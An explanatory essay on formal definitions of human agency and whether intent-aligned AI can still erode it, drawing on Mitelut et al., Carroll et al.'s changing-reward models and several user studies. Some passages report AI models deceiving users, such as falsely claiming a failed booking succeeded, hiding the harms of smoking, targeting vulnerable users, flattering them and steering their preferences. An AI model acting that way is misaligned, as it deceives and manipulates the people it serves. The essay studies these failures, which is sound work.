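# Defining and preserving human agency as an objective for AI systems

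## What is human agency, and what would it mean for an AI to preserve it?

Human agency is a person's capacity to choose goals and achieve them through their own actions. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied it for its own sake. In AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, the narrower problem is that an assistant might know exactly what someone wants, do it faithfully, and leave that person with less control over their life than before.

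Agency preservation is the requirement that an AI's actions not reduce a person's agency relative to a stated baseline, meaning the course of events we compare the AI's effect with. Using the everyday meaning of "agency", we can say that a prisoner has less of it than a free citizen, but not who has more when one person is certain to reach a single goal and another has four goals but may not reach them. An AI that weighs agency against other things has to compare such cases too, using a number or at least a ranking, so it needs a definition of agency that a machine could compute.

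### Three things called agency

Philosophers usually define agency as the capacity to act intentionally, a definition that *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) takes from Markus Schlosser. This definition separates beings with agency from things without it, but doesn't by itself show whether someone has more agency this year than last. A requirement not to reduce agency depends on that comparison. "Agency" can also mean three things that do come in degrees: the feeling of control, actual influence on events, and the range of goals open to a person.

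Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, define the sense of agency as the feeling of controlling an external event through one's own action. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* gives the example of a person who flips a light switch and feels that she made the room brighten. The feeling usually accompanies real control, but it is an unreliable gauge of it because it depends partly on how easily a person chooses an action, before that action has any effect. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* describes this component as "not a veridical perception of the actual degree of control".

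Whether a person influenced an outcome depends on what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose the lights at a pedestrian crossing run on a timer and the button does nothing. Someone who presses the button and sees the signal change may well feel in control, but the signal would have changed anyway.

The range of goals open to a person is everything they could bring about if they tried. A prisoner who controls only the lamp in his cell has complete influence over the lamp but almost no goals within reach. Even large influence can be useless if a person cannot tell what their choices will lead to. A traveller at a crossroads without signposts determines which town she reaches by choosing a road, but she reaches the town she wants only by luck.

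Agency, understood as the capacity to choose goals and bring them about, requires both influence, meaning that the person's own actions make a difference, and range, meaning that there are goals those actions can serve. The feeling of having agency needs a separate name, because an AI tasked with maximising that feeling could succeed by installing more controls that have no effect.

### A model of choice

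Formal definitions of agency mostly start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. Its states are the situations that can arise, and its actions are what the decision-maker can do in them. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Rewards are numbers that measure how good each step is. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances for the next step depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only if the modeller has included it in the state.

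A small MDP can describe a woman at home who has roads to four towns. The states are home and the towns A, B, C and D, and her actions are to set out for any one of the towns. Whichever town she picks, she arrives with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays home. If she wants to be in A, the reward is 1 for ending up there and 0 for ending up anywhere else.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. "Set out for A" is one policy, and "toss a coin between A and B" is another. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Because the outcome depends partly on chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the woman who wants A, setting out for A has an expected return of 0.5, tossing the coin 0.25, and setting out for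 B zero. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour through trial and reward. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the goal of such a system as finding the policy with the highest return.

A utility function is the quantity that an AI's designers want its choices to maximize in expectation. The sum of rewards in an MDP is one example, and it depends only on what actually happens. A utility function can also depend on what could have happened. For example, it might give weight to the woman's chance of reaching B if she had wanted to, even on a day when she goes to A. Measures of agency generally depend on what could have happened, so adding one to an AI's objective is a larger change than adding another item to the list of things the person wants.

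An ordinary MDP has one decision-maker, but adding an assistant makes two. To the woman, the assistant is part of the world she acts in. If it mends a road, one of her transition probabilities goes up, and if it locks the front door, her actions stop having any effect. So by acting, the assistant chooses which MDP she will face. On most formal accounts, her agency is a property of that MDP together with her ability to act in it.

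### Intent alignment

Much of AI safety research aims to build AI that tries to do the right thing. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI, A, as aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." By 2021, in an interview on the podcast AXRP, he was using a more specific name for this, intent alignment.

The definition concerns motives. Christiano compared the AI with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but, on Christiano's account, not more aligned. If the assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour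 because the assistant was trying to do what H wants.

He also called his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he thought "what H wants" was even more troublesome. He considered clarifying that phrase part of the alignment problem.

Intent alignment allows for honest mistakes, so harm caused by an intent-aligned AI can always be attributed to a lack of knowledge. The case for treating agency as a separate objective depends on ruling out that explanation.

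### Where the question comes from

In the preprint *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Catalin Mitelut, Benjamin Smith and Peter Vamplew called for a new line of research. One of their reasons was that agency and its preservation are hard to define even when one agent perfectly understands another. They proposed studying the problem partly in what they called "learning-free" paradigms.

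A learning-free setting is an idealised case in which the AI already knows the person's intentions and values and how the world works. Real learning systems never have this knowledge. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual reinforcement-learning agent lacks complete knowledge of both the transition probabilities and the rewards, and has to estimate them from experience. The idealisation is useful because it rules out learning errors as the cause of a loss of control. If a person still loses control to an assistant that makes no mistakes about her, better learning will not solve the problem, and the fault must lie in what the assistant maximises.

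A definition would remain hard to find even if the assistant knew everything, though the reason is less obvious. The assistant would know every transition probability in the person's MDP, both now and after any action it might take, and could predict her behaviour and her satisfaction. It still would not know which of those probabilities make up her agency, or how much of a gain in one would make up for a loss in another. Those are questions about what to count, and observing the woman or the roads further would not help answer them unless her own values already contain the answer.

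Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen and the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Mitelut and his co-authors treated agency as forward-looking, defining it as a person's ability to select goals for her own well-being, free from domination and limitation. Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. Limitation means lacking the means to reach the goals one has selected. They expressed agency as a sum of contributions from a person's possible future goals. They also distinguished feeling like an agent from being a cause of events, and held that an AI could leave the feeling intact while the person lost causal power.

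"Agency foundations" was their name for the research they found missing. catubc, in *Agency Foundations*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong by the user who also posted a summary of the preprint there, describes its subject as the nature of agency in humans, in artificial agents, and in the dealings between them. Part of the work is empirical: how biological, psychological and socioeconomic forces shape people's control over the world, and how AI systems acquire control over their own surroundings. The rest concerns whether AI systems deplete human control or add to it. The preprint named four topics to begin with:

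- benevolent game theory, which concerns how a well-meaning and much more capable agent should treat a weaker one;
- algorithmic foundations of human rights;
- interpretability work on how neural networks represent agency;
- reinforcement learning from internal states.

The four are at very different stages. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, was already an active field in 2023, while benevolent game theory was little more than a proposal.

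A revised version, *Position: Intent-Aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing a view instead of reporting a result. It argued that truthful AI systems aligned solely to human intent are insufficient, and that the long-term agency of humans "may be a more robust standard" and may need to be separated out and explicitly optimised. The abstract's "may" is a better guide than the title's "must" to how much the paper established.

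Mitelut and colleagues' idea of an aligned system also differs a little from Christiano's, which concerns what the AI is trying to do. They had in mind systems that do not deceive their users and whose actions or recommendations people might judge consistent with their own intentions and goals. An assistant that knows everything, means well and tells the truth satisfies both descriptions, so the difference matters little in the learning-free setting.

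### The four-towns example

Suppose the woman with roads to four towns has such an assistant, which acts once, before she sets out. She wants to go to A today, and the assistant knows this for certain, as well as the state of every road. It can LEAVE things alone. It can DRIVE her to A, in which case she ends up in A whatever she does. Or it can REPAIR all the roads, which raises her chance of arriving from 0.5 to 0.8 for every town.

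A goal's attainability is the probability that a person reaches it if they pursue it. The assistant's choice determines the attainability of four goals, one for each town, and therefore her chance of getting today's wish.

| Assistant's action | Attainability of A | of B | of C | of D | Chance that she gets today's wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DRIVE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
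| REPAIR | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose the assistant's utility is 1 if she ends the day where she wants to be and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then 0.5 for LEAVE, 1 for DRIVE and 0.8 for REPAIR, so an assistant that serves only her intent chooses DRIVE. It has understood her correctly, and she has no complaint about where she ends up. She may even feel that she got there by her own choice. But she would have arrived in A even if she had set out for B.

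This result depends largely on the assistant being certain of what she wants. Suppose it only thinks she wants A with probability p, and has to act before it finds out. DRIVE then succeeds with probability p, while REPAIR still succeeds with probability 0.8 because she will set out for whichever town she wants. The assistant therefore prefers REPAIR whenever p is below 0.8, and it keeps all four towns within her reach only because it doesn't know which one she wants. That reason weakens as the assistant learns more about her, and disappears once p exceeds 0.8. An assistant that seems to respect a person's options while it is still learning about her may therefore have a utility function that places no value on them.

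The example is deliberately simple, with one person, one day, a wish that does not change, and nobody else on the roads, but it shows where definitions of agency must differ. REPAIR makes every town more attainable than LEAVE does, so any measure that rises with attainability ranks REPAIR above LEAVE. DRIVE raises the attainability of A from 0.5 to 1, the highest in the table, and lowers that of three other towns from 0.5 to 0. Whether this is a loss of agency, and how large, depends on how a measure weighs one certain goal against three lost ones. It also matters that under DRIVE the woman does nothing to help herself reach A, so A counts fully in a measure based only on which goals she would reach, but not at all in a measure of what her own actions bring about.

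## Why might an AI that serves a person's intent perfectly still reduce their agency?

In the four-towns example, the assistant closes off three towns with a single action, and anyone watching could see it happen. Mitelut and his co-authors, in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, worried about a slower loss, in which an assistant gradually changes the wishes it serves. Their argument doesn't require an AI that lies, misunderstands people or seeks power for itself. It has four premises and a conclusion:

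1. A person's intentions come partly from her surroundings, and an AI acts on those surroundings.
2. An AI that aims at human approval leaves it to the person to notice whether its actions are harming her.
3. Nothing in that aim represents the options she has lost.
4. People with simpler, more predictable wishes are easier to satisfy.
5. Therefore, an AI that becomes very good at satisfying people will reduce their agency, and they will go on approving of it.

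They put the conclusion strongly, writing that agency "will be lost by design rather than accident".

Few people would dispute that surroundings shape intentions. The preprint argues that the usual picture of alignment leaves this out by treating human judgement as a fixed point that the AI has to match. One reader of the online summary replied that cities, capitalism, religion and mass media deplete agency too. Since influence on people's wishes is not new, the argument also depends on the claim that an AI would influence them in the direction that makes its own task easier.

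Under some definitions of alignment, such as one by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, an aligned AI takes no actions that people would judge to be bad. That test fails if people can't tell when they are losing control. Mitelut and his co-authors thought that the feeling of agency would not warn them, because it evolved only as a stand-in for real control, though the two stayed close for most of history. They concluded that AI systems, not humans, should evaluate how AI affects human agency. This remedy is awkward because people would give up control over judging how much control they have. It also makes a precise definition of agency more urgent, because the AI would have to apply it without human correction.

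They also held that becoming predictable in itself reduces a person's power. This is doubtful as stated, because prediction reduces a person's options only if somebody acts on it. A regular customer whose waiter can predict her order can still choose anything on the menu, unless, for instance, the restaurant stops stocking the other dishes because of that prediction.

In the learning-free setting, the assistant already knows the person's wishes, so it gains nothing by making them more predictable, but it can still gain by making them easier to satisfy. Suppose the woman with roads to four towns wants to go to town A on some days and town B on others. The assistant always knows which, but its car goes only to A. When she wants A, it can drive her there and score 1. When she wants B, it can score at most 0.8, by repairing the roads. If a remark at breakfast could change her wish from B to A,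 the assistant would gain 0.2 by making it. It would still have understood her perfectly, and she would get what she wanted more often.

This gain exists only if the assistant's utility function counts the wish she ends up with. If it counts the wish she woke up with, and that wish was B, driving her to A scores zero and the remark is pointless. Telling the assistant to do what she wants doesn't settle which wish counts, and choosing between objectives when preferences change is a separate problem.

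### Three simulations

The preprint illustrated the argument with simulations of a human-like learner choosing repeatedly among four actions. The learner used temporal-difference learning, a method that corrects an estimate a little after each new experience. In its simplest form, for a single repeated choice, the rule is

V(a) ← V(a) + 0.1 × (r − V(a)),

where V(a) is the estimated value of action a, r is the reward it has just paid, and 0.1 is the learning rate. Each new reward thus moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards itself.

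The four actions differed in risk but had the same average payoff. Over ten runs of 10,000 steps, the learner ranked each action best for a substantial share of the time.

| Payoff | Probability of payoff | Average payoff | Share of time ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 18% |

The learner usually prefers one action even though all the actions have the same average payoff in the long run. This preference comes from noise in its estimates. One payoff of 100 raises the estimate for the riskiest action by about 10, and the estimate then takes about 22 tries without a payoff to fall back below 1. For a while after each win, the learner therefore rates the action much too highly. A learner that knew the true averages would have no preference, so the result depends on imperfect learning and is not evidence about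 the setting without learning. It does give some support to the premise about surroundings, because this learner's preferences depend on its recent luck.

In a second set of runs, the values of the actions drifted at random, and the learner's choices stayed varied. The researchers then added an AI that worked out which action was currently best and raised its value. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random drift, but over 10,000 steps the learner's choices narrowed to a single action.

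Such a small nudge can matter because repeated nudges can add up. If the drift is an ordinary random walk, most of its steps offset one another, so after 10,000 steps a value is typically about 100 step-lengths from where it started. Over the same period, nudges of 1/200 of a step-length add up to 50 step-lengths if they all favour one action. The nudges also reinforce themselves, because a nudged action is more likely to be the best one at the next step and so to receive the next nudge.

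The simulated AI knew the learner's values perfectly and had no goals of its own, so this simulation is the closest of the three to the learning-free setting. But it assumes that recommending an option raises that option's value, which is true of only some recommendations. A messaging app becomes more useful to each person as more of her friends take up the suggestion to join, but a forecaster who recommends an umbrella does not make umbrellas better at keeping off rain.

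If we grant the assumption, the simulation shows that choice can become concentrated on one option even when the AI is neither ignorant nor malicious and has very little influence at each step. Reward would not be a useful warning sign, because the learner earned much more with the AI than without it. It is less clear whether the learner lost agency. All four actions were still available, and it had stopped choosing three of them because the remaining one now gave a higher reward. To call this a loss, we need a definition of agency under which someone can lose it while every option stays open.

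*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* tested two remedies in simulation. The first fixed the AI's picture of the learner's values at the start, as others had proposed for content recommenders that polarise their users. An AI that serves a person's original values should have less to gain from changing them. This only softened the collapse, and the paper's summary goes further, calling the results similar to those without the fix. The AI still recommends one option over the others, and under the simulation's rules the recommendation still raises that option's value. The second remedy, a hard limit on the AI's influence over the values, prevented the collapse, as one would expect, since that influence caused it.

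### Do people already want to keep their agency?

Another reader of the summary objected that people typically want to have several good options and to choose among them by their own reasoning. An AI that learned human values properly would learn this one too, so protecting agency would be a small part of a more general solution. If that is right, the premise that the AI's aim doesn't account for lost options is false for any AI that understands people well.

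The four-towns example shows how strong this objection is. The assistant drove the woman to A because she only wanted to be there. Suppose she also gives some weight, w, to keeping the other towns within reach, measured by their average attainability. Driving her still scores 1, since it leaves the other towns at zero. Repairing the roads now scores 0.8 + 0.8w, which is higher whenever w is above 0.25. An assistant that serves only her intent will therefore protect her options if she cares about them that much, with no separate objective for agency. Otherwise it will drive her, which is what she wants on balance.

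The co-author who posted the summary broadly agreed with the objection but made two points in reply. The first was that agency needs priority over other values and probably has to stand outside ordinary optimisation. According to the preprint, an AI that models many human values without ranking any of them will keep giving up the ones that are hard to satisfy for easier ones.

This point is weaker than it looks, because an assistant that trades away some of the woman's options on terms she would accept has not misjudged what she wants. A long series of small trades might leave her somewhere she would never have agreed to go, but an assistant that looked ahead would consider their combined effect. Unless the assistant fails to look ahead, a separate objective of preserving her agency changes the outcome only where it overrides what she wants, and that needs a justification other than her intent.

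The second point was that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can be worn down. If so, the assistant might change w. Under the plain sum used above, it would gain nothing by lowering w, because its best possible score never rises as w falls. But suppose its score is instead the fraction she gets of the most she could hope for, which is 1 + w if she could be certain of reaching any town. Repairing the roads then scores 0.8 whatever w is. Driving her scores 1/(1 + w), which rises to 1 as w falls to zero, so the assistant scores highest when she doesn't care about her options at all.

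An approval rating is probably closer to the second way of scoring, since people tend to rate what they get against what they hoped for. So the reply has some force against an AI that aims at approval, if that AI can change what people want.

### Experiments on approval and changing wishes

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one set-up, a user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

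In another set-up, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The trained model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and users went ahead far more often. Nobody had given the model the aim of influencing anyone. However, the designers had arranged for users who went ahead to enjoy the experience and rate the model's later messages more highly, an assumption they called unrealistic. In simulated therapy conversations, though, Williams and colleagues found that even if only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while treating everyone else properly.

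The New York example closely fits the premise about easy wishes, because the model couldn't satisfy the user's wish and got a better rating for weakening it than for admitting failure. But a model that lies about a booking is not trying to do what the user wants, so the experiment shows a failure of intent alignment, not the effects of achieving it. The preprint's argument shifts between serving intent and winning approval, and this evidence concerns approval.

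Training on approval can also reinforce what a user already thinks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model against a learned estimate of what human raters prefer. It shows that, to a first approximation, training makes the model agree with users more if its agreeing answers have a higher average estimated reward than its other answers. It also identifies when bias in the raters' preferences produces such a gap. The analysis covers the model's behaviour rather than its effect on users, and a user whose assistant always agrees with her might keep exactly the wishes she had.

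*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a deployed chat model, reports related problems that made predicted thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanking the model or saying good night, so the signal rewarded flattery. They often gave none to an early clarifying question, so it also favoured long answers over asking what the person meant. The developers kept it only as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

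Approval training and changes in users' wishes could also reinforce each other. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes a loop that could form if users' preferences drift towards a model's existing tendencies and developers then retrain the model on those preferences. It calls this a plausible way for a trait to grow stronger, although such growth was rare in another form of repeated training that it tested.

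*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a language model every weekday. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with its user. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions finished the month with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.83 points.

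A developer who relied on ratings from single conversations would therefore tend to pick versions that raise this demand, and would overestimate how much people keep liking them. This is an inference, because Kirk and colleagues set the model's behaviour directly rather than training it on approval. Their results also suggest that selecting for approval would not increase the trait indefinitely, since the most relationship-seeking version was less appealing than a moderate one.

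An AI can also make the alternatives to it less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies of AI that flatters and agrees with its users. In one, people discussed personal situations every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used no AI. The effect named in the title is close to the reverse of the preprint's nudge, because the other options lose value and the recommended one doesn't have to gain any.

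*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check on whether people's wishes narrow as well as change. In its 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about a randomly assigned type of topic. Before and after the trial, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human.

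| Group | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Participants' preferences moved towards the AI mainly when the conversations were personal or open-ended. These preferences are self-reported, and people may not act on them. The researchers also did not train the model on participants' approval.

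Human partners also have this influence. In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. Talking to either kind of partner made people more likely to choose that kind next time, even if they had originally asked for the other.

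Participants in the month-long trial did not come to want fewer kinds of partner. They answered the two questions separately, so adding the percentages gives the average number of partners, out of two, that a participant would choose. That average was 1.08 both before and after the trial, and in the personal-topics group it went from 1.14 to 1.16. The preprint's simulation ended with one option left, whereas in the trial the balance between two options shifted and most people still chose a human. Shi and colleagues leave open whether the shift would level off or continue until some people never preferred human company.

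## What stays undecided when the AI knows everything the person wants?

A question about agency is technical if more data, more computation or greater accuracy would settle it. It is conceptual if two observers could agree on every fact and forecast and still answer it differently. In the four-towns example, how likely the woman is to reach town B if she sets out for it is a technical question. Whether she loses agency when her assistant drives her to A is a conceptual question, because observers who accept all the same probabilities can still disagree about whether they amount to a loss of agency.

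In practice, the two kinds of question are mixed. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* concedes that calculating an action's effects on everyone's future agency may be intractable. A faster computer would help with that, but someone would still have to decide what to compute. Similarly, the assistant whose remark at breakfast changes a person's wish from B to A can predict that effect perfectly and still not know which wish it should serve.

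### Values that an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, where each state θ covers whatever affects her judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods;
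- A, the AI's actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the chance that an action leads to a given next state of the world and a given next cognitive state;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

An ordinary MDP has only one reward function. In a DR-MDP, the AI's actions can change the person, and different versions of her can score the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They assume that the AI knows all these reward functions and how they change, so it doesn't have to learn them.

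In one of their examples, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob in his natural state and Bob as a conspiracy theorist disagree about both actions.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's reward | 10 | −100 |
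| Influenced Bob's reward | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the AI adds up his rewards as he experiences them. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing him the theories earns 100, so the AI converts him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, one of which is adding up rewards as they occur. The next table applies each one to Bob over three steps.

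| Objective | Whose values judge each step | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Bob's as they would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | 30 | Forbidden |
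| Myopic reward | Bob's at that step, ignoring all later steps | 10 at first step | −100 at first step |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designers choose | 30 (natural) or −300 (influenced) | −300 (natural) or 300 (influenced) |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version he could become | Allowed | Forbidden |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one for which any alternative that is better for one version is worse for another.

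Real-time reward and final reward both allow the AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. With final reward, this is worthwhile even in a single step, because Bob passes judgement after he has changed. Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues match real-time reward to recommender systems trained on clicks, and final reward to RLHF, since raters judge an answer only after reading it.

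Initial reward protects Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If the AI had first met him as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and if he recovered by chance, it would convert him again. Initial reward can also push a person away from his starting values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he then rates each step at −10. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because without the AI he would have kept longing to be a poet. Under final reward, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, presumably so that he longs for poetry again when he judges the whole course of events.

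Myopic reward rules out long campaigns of influence but permits quick ones. Clickbait earns its reward immediately, and the reader's disillusionment comes later. An AI that looked further ahead would take that disillusionment into account, but it would also see the delayed gains from converting someone like Bob. Carroll and colleagues consider real-time reward when a person has two possible reward functions and cannot change back. They prove that if her long-run average reward could be higher after the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause it. More computation therefore makes the AI better at pursuing an objective without showing whether the objective is the right one.

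Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave Bob alone, but they may also prevent much that is useful. A teaching assistant that isn't allowed to alter how a pupil's values develop can't foster a love of mathematics. Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right version of the person, but how to choose that version was the original question.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. They also conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could still make acceptable trade-offs, because people help one another without a theory of how to do it.

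Treating θ as part of the state of the world leaves a single reward function but doesn't avoid the problem, because that function still has to assign a number to Bob's conversion. If it uses his values at each step, it is the same as real-time reward.

The comparison also depends on scoring both Bobs' preferences on a common scale. If natural Bob's objection counted as −1,000 instead of −100, an AI maximizing real-time reward would leave him alone over 12 steps but convert him over 13. Philosophers and economists dispute whether comparisons between a person's different selves make sense.

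Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once energised. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so any objective that uses only these numbers must treat the two alike, even though many people who would protect Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana.

As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, this argument depends partly on how much the model leaves out. An AI that knew everything would also know that the conspiracy theories were false and that exercise was good for Diana, so the example does not prove that the question would stay open once all the facts were known. It still shows that somebody has to decide which facts make influence legitimate, and the reward numbers don't determine that.

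None of the eight objectives counts the options a person keeps, except to the extent that one of her possible selves values them. An AI could make three towns unreachable for her without changing her values.

### Limits and weights

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to govern it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, since inaction always passes its test. In four of Carroll and colleagues' own five examples, ParetoUD does recommend inaction. In the fifth, it recommends that an AI make a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks as much water as he originally wanted to.

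Kanwal and Tran would instead have an AI maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit covers conflict between layers of her preferences, such as her momentary wants and her lasting values, and another covers her dissatisfaction when she looks back. Each has the form J(τ) ≤ ε, where τ is the course of events, J measures the conflict or dissatisfaction, and ε is the most the AI may cause. Better data could improve the estimate of J, but someone would still have to decide how large ε should be. Dissatisfaction is also measured by the preferences the person has at the end, so someone who ended up a contented conspiracy theorist would not breach that limit. Protecting such a person would depend on Kanwal and Tran's further requirements that the person's values rest on sound beliefs and that the AI not manipulate her.

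An AI could also give weight to several of a person's selves at once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that rational choice should combine the values of past, present and expected future selves. In its simulations, tying an AI more closely to people's past preferences lowered the population's utility, though faster updating could offset some of the harm. This is evidence against giving all the weight to the past. But the simulations can't show which weights are right, because someone must first decide whose values, and from what time, define utility.

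The problem arises even if no AI has influenced anyone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift over time, and asks whether an AI should follow the earlier judgements, the latest ones or some combination. It suggests giving weight to later judgements if they reflect better-formed preferences. Data could show that someone had deliberated longer before the later judgement, but someone would still have to decide whether longer deliberation makes a preference better formed.

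### Does being predictable reduce agency?

Mitelut and his co-authors suggested a "Turing-like test" for human agency, in which an AI tries to predict a person's choices. They wrote that the AI can be said to pre-empt her agency if its accuracy is above some threshold, such as 30%.

That threshold means nothing without a chance rate, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. With two equally likely options, guessing is right 50% of the time, so a predictor with 30% accuracy does worse than a coin. With four, the chance rate is 25%, and 30% is only slightly better. One way to correct for this is to calculate how much of the gap between chance and perfection a predictor closes:

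(accuracy − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate).

| Equally likely options | Chance rate | Corrected score at 30% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.29 |

Habits make choices easier to predict too. If the woman goes to A on seven days out of ten, a predictor that always names A is right 70% of the time without any information about what she wants today. The preprint also cites brain-scanning studies in which researchers predicted simple choices, such as pressing a button with the left or right hand, several seconds before people moved. It reports only that these predictions were better than chance, which for two equally likely choices could mean any accuracy above 50%.

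A corrected test would show how predictable someone is, and more data would make the result more precise. But a person can be predicted without being controlled, as when a waiter predicts a regular customer's order. A forecast that nobody acts on doesn't change any measure that depends only on what the woman's actions would bring about.

When an assistant acts on its forecast of a person's choice, rather than only making the forecast, greater accuracy can make her loss of control harder to notice. Suppose the assistant drives her to whichever town it predicts she will choose, regardless of what she does. She will soon object if it is right only 30% of the time. But if it is always right, every trip ends where she would have chosen to go, so her travel record won't show that her choice of road no longer affects where she ends up.

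Mitelut and his co-authors also asked whether people would still be agents if they could no longer foresee how AI systems' actions would affect the world. This worry is stronger, because people would then be like the traveller at a crossroads without signposts, whether or not anyone could predict their choices.

On some definitions, though, predictability matters in itself. *Agency in Physics* (2020) distinguishes several notions of agency. An "internal agent" has complex inner dynamics that we could reconstruct, while an "independent agent", such as a man deciding whether to open a door, has inner dynamics too complex for us to reconstruct. If an AI learned to model the man well enough, he would move from the second category to the first, even though he had not changed. We can use better models to find out which category he belongs to, but not to decide whether an AI ought to keep him there.

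### Does "agency" name one thing?

Those categories depend partly on what an observer can work out. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments about how to describe the system. They start from the view that a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it.

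They argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. The boundary around a person holding a stick could include or exclude the stick. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model contains. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have that as its goal, so an observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

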